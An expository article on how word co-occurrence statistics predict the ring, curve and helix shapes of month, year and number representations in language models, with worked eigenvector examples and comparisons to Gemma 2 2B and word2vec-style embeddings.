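# Testing Predictions from Corpus Statistics about Curved Representations in Language Models

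## Word counts, embeddings and the shapes found in language models

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. The network represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors for related words often form a regular shape. The vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order. Those for the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve with two ends, and those for whole numbers lie along a helix. These shapes form during training without anyone designing them, and researchers find much the same ones in models of different makes and sizes.

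One proposed explanation for the ring starts from the training text. Months close together in the calendar appear near each other in text more often than months half a year apart, and a table of these counts may be enough to determine the ring. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived formulas that predict the shape from word counts. They proved their results for simple word-embedding models, so how well the formulas hold for large language models has to be measured.

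### Tokens, vectors and counts

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units a language model works on. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 361, and that Llama-3.1-8B has one for every whole number up to 999. Gemma-2-9B has only single-digit tokens for numbers, according to Subhash Kantamneni's blog post of the same title, so it receives 361 as three tokens.

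The model stores one fixed vector for each token, its static embedding. The token "May" has the same static embedding in "She was born in May" and in "She knocked. May I come in?" Older systems such as word2vec consist of little more than a table of such vectors, learned from which words occur near one another.

A language model starts with a token's static embedding. Each layer then adds something it computes from the earlier tokens, and the vector at a given layer is called an activation. The vectors for "May" the month and "May" the verb start out identical but become different because different words precede them. Karkada and colleagues saw this effect of context in the arrangement of the months, which grew rounder from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

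Co-occurrence is a property of the text and involves no model. To count it, one chooses a window size and records which words appear together within that window. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of a window of four words on either side. In the sentence "The fair opens in June and closes in July", the two months are four words apart, so this window counts the pair once, while a three-word window would miss it.

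Many researchers also give more weight to pairs of words that are closer together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) uses a 16-word window in which direct neighbours count 16 and words at the far edge count 1, so June and July in the example would count 13. Its corpus, or body of text, is a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia in which each month occurs about 3,000 times.

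Raw counts of how often two words appear together mostly reflect how common each word is. For example, "the" appears near almost every other word. The normalized co-occurrence matrix, written M*, corrects for this. It has one entry per word pair, which is positive when the two words appear together more often than chance would predict and negative when they appear together less often.

### How to describe a shape nobody can draw

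Activations in the Llama-2 models have between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, so they have to be reduced to a few dimensions before they can be plotted. The usual method is principal component analysis. For example, if we plot the heights and arm spans of a thousand people, the points form a long thin cloud because the two measurements rise together. The direction along the cloud, which is roughly overall size, is the first principal component. The second is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining variation. The same procedure works for month vectors, which have thousands of measurements instead of two, but a plot of two components shows only the part of the shape that lies in that plane.

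A Gram matrix describes the shape without a picture. Put the four seasons on a circle: winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the Gram matrix lists it for every pair:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
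| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Rotating the whole circle changes no entry in the table, and the table alone is enough to reconstruct the circle, up to rotation and reflection. This makes the table convenient for comparing two models, whose axes are unrelated, or a model with a corpus, since M* also has one number for each pair of words.

The same example also illustrates Fourier modes, which are sine and cosine waves over an ordered set of items. In seasonal order, the first coordinates are 1, 0, −1, 0, a cosine wave that completes one oscillation a year, and the second coordinates are 0, 1, 0, −1, the matching sine wave. Plotting this slowest pair of modes against each other gives the ring. Faster modes are its overtones. Among the twelve months, a mode with two oscillations a year has the same value for January and July, and adding a little of this mode in another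 dimension bends the ring out of its plane. Modes over numbers are usually described by their period T, the number of steps in one oscillation. For example, a mode with T = 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27.

A linear probe tests whether a quantity can be read from a vector by multiplying each entry by a fixed weight and adding the results. The researcher fits the weights on examples with known answers, then tries them on new ones. If a probe turns the activation for "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" into a number near 1975, and does as well on songs outside its training set, the release year is linearly readable.

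### Coordinates for places and dates

In an early large study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through the Llama-2 and Pythia models and fitted linear probes to the activations. In the largest Llama-2 model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude for places around the world and 84% of the variation in the death years of historical figures. They explained only 36% of the variation in location for places within New York City. More flexible, nonlinear probes performed hardly better.

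A model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn the map from the labels. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when they fitted the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put nearer to its true location than it put the place itself, where 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the missing countries. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance, which they took as weak evidence that the model itself holds something like a map.

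In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found similar signals using only the text vectors that commercial services return. They drew an axis from a few early State of the Union speeches to a few late ones, ranked speeches by their position along it, and recovered a meaningful chronological order.

### Rings

Until then, most researchers assumed that a model represents each concept along a single direction, though there were hints of other shapes. Small networks trained only on clock-style arithmetic arranged their numbers in circles, and the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark positions in a text form a helix. But these findings either came from toy models or concerned only position, so they gave little evidence about how models represent what words mean.

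In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that need more than one direction to represent. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the principal components. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, they found weekdays and months arranged on rings in calendar order. The rings usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the whole group was active. They also intervened on the activations, and the results indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these rings for calendar arithmetic.

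The months and weekdays in Mistral 7B form only approximate rings. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots them in three dimensions and shows that they weave up and down through the third. The paper also reports loops in one of OpenAI's text embedding models for the dates of the year and for colour names, which follow the order of the colour wheel.

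It is also unclear whether any activations lie between the points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and found that the activations form seven clusters with empty space between them. So for weekdays, researchers have found seven points in the right order and interpolated a continuous circle through them.

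The arrangement does show up in behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that the probabilities Llama 3.1 8B gives to the names of weekdays and months also form rings, and that distances along those rings roughly match distances along the rings of activations.

### Open curves

Years form an open curve, as expected for a sequence that does not repeat. Engels and colleagues had found representations of the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Modell and colleagues looked at the same activations in three dimensions and saw a single curve that bends through all three. Starting from 1900, the order of the years along the curve is almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, where 1 means identical order.

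The most detailed picture of such a curve comes from the number of characters since the last line break, which a model needs to continue text of fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied this count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. A linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count, but the model's activations did not follow a straight line as the count increased. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six principal components to capture 95% of the variation. These extra bends are usually called ripples.

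This result changes how to interpret the older findings on places and dates, because a good probe score shows that a coordinate can be read out but doesn't determine the shape of the representation. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, re-examined two of Gurnee and Tegmark's data sets with a probe that also fits the shape. In Llama 2-7b, release dates from 1950 to 2020 lie on a curve along which a linear readout can separate the decades. Places in the mainland United States lie on a bent sheet, on which many individual states are distinguishable.

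### The helix for numbers

Language models' representations of numbers combine an open line with cycles. Kantamneni and Tegmark took GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 after the first layer and measured how strongly they vary at each period. They found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, where the variation is much stronger than at neighbouring periods. Earlier work had found such periodic components in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that, for 0 to 99, the first principal component rises almost in a straight line with the number. Over the range 0 to 360, it jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to have a separate representation.

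A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) writes the helix for a number v as three functions, cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T) and v itself. Without v, the curve is a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark's version has one line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 37 is at 252 degrees on the circle of period 10, because it ends in 7, and at 144 degrees on the circle of period 5. With period 2, whole numbers fall on only two points of the circle, one for even numbers and one for odd.

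To see whether the model uses this structure, the authors replaced the real activation with the fitted helix and measured how much the right answer's score recovered. For addition in GPT-J, the real activation recovered 8.3 points, the helix 7.2, and a fit from the leading principal components 6.1. For multiplication by 1.5, the principal components recovered more than the helix, 6.7 points compared with 5.2. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition but misses something it uses for other tasks. The authors also found helical representations in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

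### What a prediction from counts has to answer

Researchers found nearly all of these shapes by looking for ones they already suspected. Modell's probe needs the value of the concept, such as the release year, for every example. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they are poor at showing curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues plotted curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that an autoencoder's dictionary breaks a curve into many overlapping fragments, so any single entry rarely shows the curve (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). If word counts could predict which words lie on a curve, researchers would know where to look before examining the model.

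Knowing the shape in advance can also help train a model. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June, with offsets of up to 95 months. The model got 36% right. They then trained it only to bring its internal vectors closer to ideal circles, without scoring its answers, and accuracy rose to 73%, about the same as with ordinary training on the answers.

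Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, pulled the number vectors of a small model towards a helix while it trained. This raised its accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. A helix with the numbers in shuffled order hurt performance, as did the correct helix when the task was multiplication, so training a model towards a wrongly predicted shape would make it worse.

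A useful prediction has to settle three matters:

- **Which concepts become curved.** Months and years do. Breeds of dog have no obvious order, and it is not clear in advance what they should do.
- **Which periods appear in numbers.** The peaks in GPT-J are at 2, 5 and 10, and a theory should give a reason why 3 and 7 are not among them.
- **How many dimensions each pattern receives.** A flat ring needs two and the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku take up about six, out of the thousands that a large model has to share among everything it represents.

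## How a table of counts becomes a predicted shape

The prediction starts from counts of word pairs in the November 2023 edition of English Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues converted the text to lower case, removed the punctuation and kept only the 25,000 most frequent words, which include the months, the historical years and the US states. That left 2.72 billion words from 3.37 million articles. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart, weighted as in the June and July example.

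These weights imitate word2vec, which picks a random window size between 1 and 16 as it processes the text, so close neighbours fall inside the window more often than distant ones. The results did not depend strongly on the window size or the weights.

Dividing a pair's weighted count by the total gives P(i, j), the probability that a randomly chosen pair consists of words i and j. Adding up these probabilities over all partners j gives P(i), the overall frequency of word i. If words fell at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The entry of M* is the difference between the two, divided by their average:

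M*(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ((P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)) / 2)

Suppose two words each make up one in 10,000 words. By chance, they would form one in 100 million pairs. If they actually form three in 100 million, the difference and the average are both two in 100 million, so dividing the difference by the average gives an entry of 1.

An older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of the ratio between P(i, j) and P(i)P(j). The two measures are close unless a pair is very common or very rare:

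| How often the pair occurs, compared with chance | Entry of M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | minus infinity |
| Half as often | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 times as often | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10 times as often | 1.64 | 2.30 |

M* always stays between −2 and 2. The next step fits the table with finite vectors, which would be impossible if even one entry were infinite.

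### From the table to vectors

To turn M* into word vectors, Karkada and colleagues compute its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word. If we multiply each entry in a row of the table by its column's number and add the results, we get that row's number times a constant. This constant, called the eigenvalue, is the same for every row.

The table of the four seasons, for example, has the eigenvector 1, 0, −1, 0. Multiplying the winter row by this vector gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, the summer row gives −2, and the other two rows give 0, so the eigenvalue is 2. Another eigenvector is 0, 1, 0, −1, also with eigenvalue 2.

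Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word. The coordinates come from scaling the eigenvector to length 1 and then multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The list 1, 0, −1, 0 has length √2 and eigenvalue 2, so dividing by √2 and then multiplying by √2 leaves it unchanged. The same holds for the second list, and together the two lists give back the original circle.

The rule uses the square root of each eigenvalue because an inner product multiplies two coordinates, and the two square roots multiply to give the full eigenvalue. If we keep all the eigenvectors and no eigenvalue is negative, the inner product of any two word vectors equals the entry of M* for that pair.

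A practical embedding has far fewer than 25,000 dimensions, so it keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. To see the shape of the months, one subtracts the average of the twelve month vectors from each and finds the principal components. When the embedding has enough dimensions, the twelve-by-twelve block of M* for the months determines their shape, and the other 24,988 words can be ignored. The formulas below use only this block, so they are unreliable when the embedding has few dimensions.

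### Why training reaches nearly the same vectors

Word2vec learns its vectors by gradual adjustment, without computing eigenvectors. It starts with small random vectors and processes the text, raising the inner product of the vectors for each pair of words that occur close together and lowering it for pairs drawn at random. If x is the inner product, each nearby pair adds log(1 + e^(−x)) to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and each random pair adds log(1 + e^x).

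Researchers have known since 2014 that this loss is lowest when every inner product equals the PMI of the pair. But vectors with a few hundred entries cannot match the whole PMI table, so training can only approximate it, and the 2014 result does not determine which approximation training reaches. The usual method, least squares, is a poor guess at that approximation. Pairs that rarely occur together have large negative PMI, so they dominate the squared error, and vectors fitted this way do badly on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen".

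Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the problem by simplifying the loss. As long as inner products are small, both logarithms are close to parabolas. Apart from constants, the loss for one pair of words becomes

P(i, j) × (x²/4 − x) + P(i)P(j) × (x²/4 + x)

This is again a parabola in x, and its lowest point is at x = M*(i, j), which is where the formula for M* comes from. The second change gives every pair of words the same total weight, so that common words don't dominate. Word2vec does something similar by skipping many occurrences of words such as "the". With these two changes, training amounts to finding the vectors whose inner products are closest to M* in the least-squares sense. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the solution is the leading eigenvectors of M*, each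 scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The same calculation also gives the order in which patterns are learned. When training starts from very small vectors, the variation along each eigenvector stays near zero at first, then rises steeply to its final value. The wait before this rise is roughly inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

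The proof applies to the simplified loss. There is no general formula for the best vectors under other ways of weighting the pairs. The connection to word2vec itself rests on a comparison in which the researchers trained both versions on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and found similar learning curves, principal components and scores on standard tests.

Autoencoders, which compress their input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it, also produce the ring. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The ring appeared in the learned vectors for the months and in a plain principal component analysis of the input.

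Their smaller experiment shows that the ring also depends on the kind of training. They gave an autoencoder twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a ring. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs. As the number approached twelve, each feature got its own direction and the ring disappeared. The autoencoder could cancel unwanted overlap between features because it set negative outputs to zero. In a word embedding, the inner products have to reproduce M*, so extra dimensions do not remove the ring.

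### Why symmetry gives sines and cosines

Finding the eigenvectors of a large table generally requires a computer. For the months, we can write them down by hand if the counts have translation symmetry, which means that the entry for two months depends only on the distance d between them. For example, the entry for January and March equals the entry for August and October, because both pairs are two months apart. The entry at distance d is called the kernel, C(d). Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

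Karkada and colleagues also suggest why text would have this property. Suppose each word's frequency peaks at its own time of year, as that of "ski" does in winter, and falls off before and after in the same way for every word. Then two words occur together more often the more their seasons overlap, and the overlap depends only on the time between their peaks.

Now take a cosine wave that completes n oscillations a year. Its value in month m is cos(30° × nm), since each month is 30 degrees of the year. The row of the table for month m contains two months at distance d, one earlier and one later. Their combined contribution is

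C(d) × [cos(30° × n(m + d)) + cos(30° × n(m − d))] = 2C(d) cos(30° × nd) × cos(30° × nm)

The last factor is the value of the wave in month m. The other factors are the same for every month, so adding up the whole row gives the wave back, multiplied by a constant. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is

λₙ = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(30°n) + C(2) cos(60°n) + ... + C(5) cos(150°n)] + C(6) cos(180°n)

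A sine wave with the same number of oscillations has the same eigenvalue. The two waves give each month two coordinates on the same scale, which place the months on a circle. The number of oscillations must be whole for the wave to join up between December and January. Karkada and colleagues prove the same result for evenly spaced words on closed grids of any dimension.

Translation symmetry alone does not put the months in calendar order, because the kernel determines which waves are largest. Suppose each month appeared often with the month half a year away and at chance level with all the others, with C(0) = 1 and C(6) = 0.6. The eigenvalues would be 1.6 for even n and 0.4 for odd n, so January would lie close to July. Co-occurrence has to fall with distance for the slowest wave to be the largest.

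### An example with twelve months

Let the kernel be 0.6^d, where d is the number of months between two months by the shorter way round. For distances from 0 to 6, this gives 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216, 0.130, 0.078 and 0.047. These are invented values, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The eigenvalue of the slowest wave is

λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.520 + 0.180 + 0 − 0.065 − 0.067) − 0.047 = 2.09

The other eigenvalues follow in the same way:

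| Oscillations a year | Eigenvalue | Dimensions | Share of variance after centring (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.81 | 1 | removed |
| 1 (the ring) | 2.09 | 2 | 51% |
| 2 (first overtone) | 0.80 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 2 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 1 | 3% |

Mode 0 has the same value for every month, so it contains no information about their order. Centring (subtracting the average of the twelve vectors) removes this mode. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* proves that centring leaves the other eigenvectors and eigenvalues unchanged. Mode 6 has only one dimension because it alternates between plus and minus from month to month, and the matching sine wave is zero at every month.

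The radius of the ring is √(2/12) × √2.09 = 0.590. January lies at (0.590, 0), April at (0, 0.590), July at (−0.590, 0) and October at (0, −0.590). The first overtone is a smaller circle, with a radius of 0.366, in two further dimensions. The months go round this circle twice a year, so January and July share one point on it, and April and October share the opposite point.

A plot of the first two components would show a perfect circle but leave out 49% of the variance. A third component adds one coordinate of the overtone, which lifts the ring at two opposite places and lowers it halfway between them, giving it the saddle shape of a Pringles crisp. Mistral 7B's representations of the months rise and fall in the same way.

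### Exponential kernels for loops and lines

The kernel in this example falls by the same factor with every step. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential kernel like this also fits the real counts for months and years well. They write the kernel as e^(−distance/s) and measure position on a scale from −1 to 1, which covers the whole calendar year or the whole range of years. The width s is the distance over which the kernel falls to 37% of its starting value.

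On a closed loop, they add up the kernel over every way round, because "January" near "April" may refer to the previous January or to the next one. With many points on the loop, the wavenumber of mode n is kₙ = πn, and its amplitude is

aₙ = √(2s / (1 + s²kₙ²))

A factor of 0.6 per month corresponds to s = 0.33. The formula then gives a ring 1.59 times as wide as its first overtone, close to the 1.61 in the example with twelve points. A larger s raises this ratio, but it always stays below 2. With an exponential kernel, the first overtone therefore always has more than half the amplitude of the ring, so the months cannot lie on a flat circle.

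Years do not form a loop, so their waves do not have to join up. The table still has the same value along each diagonal, but the years near either end have neighbours on only one side, and the argument with pairs of months no longer works. Karkada and colleagues used a special property of the exponential kernel to turn the problem into the equation for a vibrating spring, whose solutions are again sines and cosines. The formula for the amplitudes stays the same, but the two ends change the wavenumbers:

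- For odd n, kₙ = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(s kₙ), and the wave is a sine.
- For even n, kₙ = nπ/2 + arctan(kₙ / (1 + s(1 + s)kₙ²)), and the wave is a cosine, shifted so that its average is zero.

These equations have to be solved numerically because kₙ appears on both sides. With s = 0.5, the first three waves complete 0.73, 1.11 and 1.62 oscillations between the first year and the last. On a loop, the first three frequencies would be 1, 2 and 3. The waves on a line, unlike those on a loop, also do not come in pairs of equal size. Plotting the first wave against the second gives an open curve shaped like a horseshoe.

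These waves help explain how a linear probe can read a date from a bent curve, because a weighted sum of enough sine waves comes close to a straight line. For evenly spaced words on a loop, Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe using the R slowest frequencies leaves at most about 0.61/R of the variation in position unexplained. With six frequencies, this limit is about a tenth.

### What is fitted and what is predicted

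The researchers fit the width s to the counts in M*, without using the word vectors. When the words are years, some entries of M* are negative, so the researchers also shift the kernel by a constant. They expect centring to remove the effect of this shift. The formulas then predict the order of the words along the curve, the frequency of the wave in each principal component and the relative amplitudes of the waves.

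The relative amplitudes are the most demanding of these predictions because they depend on the measured kernel. On a loop, the whole-number frequencies follow from translation symmetry, whatever the kernel. The calendar order is partly an input, because one needs it to calculate the distance between two months. The comparison tests whether the vectors follow that order too. One can also compute the eigenvectors of the measured table directly, without the calendar or a value for s. Karkada and colleagues use numerical computation for unevenly spaced words such as the US states, but they calculate that table from distances on the map.

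The formulas do not predict where on the ring January lies, because rotating a sine and cosine pair within its plane gives an equally good solution. Comparing the prediction with measurements therefore requires rotating one to fit the other first.

The exponential kernel also fits badly at distance zero, which corresponds to the entries of M* that pair a word with itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that an error there adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it cannot change the order of the modes. But it can change their shares of the variance. In the twelve-month example, lowering C(0) from 1 to 0.8 raises the ring's share from 51% to 63%.

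### Negative eigenvalues

The formulas assume that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative ones as positive ones. In a table of just two words, for example, the words might often occur near each other, giving an entry of 1, while each occurs near itself exactly as often as chance predicts, giving an entry of 0. This table has eigenvalues of 1 and −1. No two vectors can have these inner products, because a vector whose inner product with itself is 0 has length zero, so its inner product with the other vector is also 0.

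Word2vec avoids this problem by storing two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Only the inner products between the two kinds of vector have to match M*. Along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the two vectors can have components of opposite sign.

The shape of the words then depends on a modified table, |M*|, which keeps the eigenvectors of M* but replaces each eigenvalue with its absolute value. In the example, |M*| has 1 for each word with itself and 0 for the pair, so the two word vectors are at right angles even though the words often occur together. This derivation assumes that the two sets of vectors start as rotated copies of each other. Without such a condition, the word vectors could be stretched in any direction while still matching M*.

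Predicting the size of the shape therefore requires fitting the kernel to |M*|, which requires the eigenvectors of the entire 25,000-word table. Fitting it to M* requires only the counts for the months or years in question. Karkada and colleagues chose this simpler fit, so their formulas usually get the absolute scale wrong, though the frequencies and relative amplitudes still appear to be right.

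When the researchers split M* for the months into its positive and negative parts, each part depended almost entirely on the distance between months. Sines and cosines are therefore still the eigenvectors of |M*|, which explains why the frequencies agree. This argument doesn't cover the relative amplitudes, because the kernel of |M*| could have a different form from that of M*. The researchers observed that the amplitudes agree in Wikipedia but did not prove that they must.

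### Symmetries other than shifts

Shifting every month by one place leaves an ideal month table unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the theory to other groups of moves that leave a table unchanged. A group is a set of moves that can be combined and undone. The eigenvectors then form blocks, and each move mixes only the coordinates within a block. For the months, a block is a sine and cosine pair that completes n cycles per year, and a shift by one month rotates it by 30n degrees.

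The 24 major and minor triads have a larger symmetry group, which includes moving all notes up or down and turning chords upside down, which swaps major and minor. The main blocks are planes that contain two circles of the same radius, one for the major chords and one for the minor. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the symmetries are the rotations of a sphere. The waves are then spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere, in blocks of 3, 5, 7 and more dimensions. The first block gives the sphere itself, and the later blocks are higher-frequency waves on it. As with the months, the symmetry determines the patterns and the kernel determines their sizes. The formula for the sphere assumes that the words cover it evenly, but named stars and constellations do so only roughly.

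## Months and weekdays: the predicted ring against the measured one

The formulas for the ring assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* tests this on text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. The paper groups the entries of the month table by distance, from 0 to 6 months, and averages each group. These seven averages account for 87% of the variation in the table (R² = 0.87).

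Karkada and colleagues found the same regularity in their Wikipedia corpus, which is 160 times as large. The symmetry is therefore approximate but strong, and the next step is to measure how much the remaining differences between months distort the ring.

### The ring and its overtone

From the text8 counts, the paper computed word vectors for the months after discarding most uses of "may" as a verb. The first two principal components contain the ring and the next two contain the first overtone:

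| | Ring | First overtone |
|---|---|---|
| Step from one month to the next, ideal | 30° | 60° |
| Step from one month to the next, median | 31° | 66° |
| Eigenvalues of the two components | 2.17 and 1.59 | 0.88 and 0.76 |
| Match of each component with the expected wave | 0.99 and 0.86 | 0.92 and 0.88 |

The last row gives the share of each eigenvector made up of sine and cosine waves with the expected number of oscillations. For a random direction, this share would be about 0.17.

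Exact symmetry would make the two eigenvalues in each pair equal. The measured ones differ, so the ring is an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide. On average, it is about 1.5 times as wide as its overtone, below the limit of 2 that follows from an exponential kernel.

The paper predicts each month's position from the seven averages and measures the angle between the predicted and actual vectors. The mean cosine of this angle over the four components is 0.96, which corresponds to about 16 degrees. With shuffled month labels, the mean is 0.35, and 95% of the shuffles score below 0.53.

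However, the prediction and the vectors come from the same table of counts, so the score of 0.96 measures how little the irregularities in the table disturb the ring. It is not evidence about a language model trained on other text.

### Gemma 2 2B and the days of the year

For that comparison, Karkada and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with 2 billion parameters. They gave it the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month in turn, and recorded the activation at the last token. The predicted shape comes from the Wikipedia counts alone.

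Gemma's representations of the months form a ring in calendar order, as predicted. Their Gram matrix also has the predicted diagonal bands, with high values for neighbouring months and low values for months half a year apart. The evidence is a set of side-by-side plots, without a numerical score like the cosine above. It supports the order of the months and the general shape of the ring more strongly than the exact sizes of the overtones.

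Twelve points are also too few to show the faster waves clearly, because a wave with four oscillations a year has only three points per oscillation. Karkada and colleagues therefore went back to Wikipedia and treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, which gave them 365 points around the year.

They then plotted pairs of principal components against each other. For example, plotting a wave that oscillates once a year against one that oscillates twice can give a figure of eight. The shape of these patterns, called Lissajous curves, depends on the frequencies, sizes and relative positions of the two waves. The curves for the dates followed the predicted ones. This is a more detailed check than the ring of months, but it again uses word vectors computed from counts.

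### Deleting every pair of months

The formulas use only the twelve-by-twelve block of M* for the months. To test whether the ring depends on this block, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which turns all 144 entries into zeros. They left the rest of the table, about 625 million entries, unchanged. The formulas would then put all twelve months at the same point.

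The researchers then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions from the edited table. The months still lay on a ring in the correct order. The inner products between their vectors were even close to the original entries, which the edit had removed.

The paper's abstract gives the removal of all sentences containing two months as an example of such a change, but editing the table is milder. If a sentence mentions December, January and snow, the edit removes only the link between the two months, so each keeps its link with "snow".

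A small example shows how such links can restore a deleted value. Suppose a table contains December, January and ten winter words, and every entry is 1. If we set the four entries that involve only the two months to 0, the best one-dimensional embedding still gives December and January an inner product of 0.75. A single dimension can represent the general pattern, that all these words go together, but cannot also represent the exception. The inner product would be 0.33 with only one winter word and 0.96 with a hundred.

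### Which words bring the ring back

Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation on much smaller tables. One contained only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with zeros for all pairs of months. The resulting vectors still placed the months in order on a ring. When they replaced the seasonal words with the words "one" to "seventeen", the months appeared in no clear order. Number words are not tied to a season, so their counts contain no information about which months are close together.

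To find seasonal words, the researchers measured how strongly each word's vector was associated with each of the twelve month vectors. They treated each strength as an arrow pointing to that month's position on a clock face, then added the arrows together. The arrows should nearly cancel for a word like "the", but add up to a long arrow pointing towards winter for a word like "ski". The researchers ranked all words by the length of this total arrow and kept the top 100.

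Adding more of these helper words brought the rebuilt ring closer to the original. The error was proportional to one over the square root of their number, so using four times as many halved it.

The arrows used to choose helpers point to the months' positions on the clock face, so this method uses the calendar order and favours words that will reproduce the ring. But words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly and from a higher level, so some seasonal information must be spread across ordinary vocabulary.

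### A hidden season

To explain these results, Karkada and colleagues turn their idea of seasonal peaks in word frequency into a model. If word i peaks at time tᵢ, its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g has its maximum at zero, falls off equally on both sides and averages zero over the year. The model also assumes that, at any given time of year, words occur independently of one another. Averaging over the year then gives

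P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) × g(u + Δ) over all times u. Only the time between the two peaks matters, so the model has the required symmetry.

Suppose g is a cosine wave with amplitude 0.8, so each word is 80% more common than average at its peak and 80% less common half a year later. Two words then occur together 32% more often than chance if they have the same peak, 32% less often if their peaks are half a year apart, and exactly as often as chance if their peaks are three months apart.

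The model also explains why the ring survives the deletion. With N seasonal words, each eigenvalue of the table is a sum over N entries, so the eigenvalues and the gaps between those of different waves grow in proportion to N. But the deletion always affects the same 144 entries. Since the entries of M* lie between −2 and 2, no eigenvalue of the change is larger than 24 in size, however many seasonal words there are.

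By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a change to a table rotates an eigenvector only slightly if the change is small compared with the gap between its eigenvalue and the others. With enough seasonal words, the leading waves and the months' positions on them therefore stay almost the same. The deletion mostly affects eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which a low-dimensional embedding leaves out.

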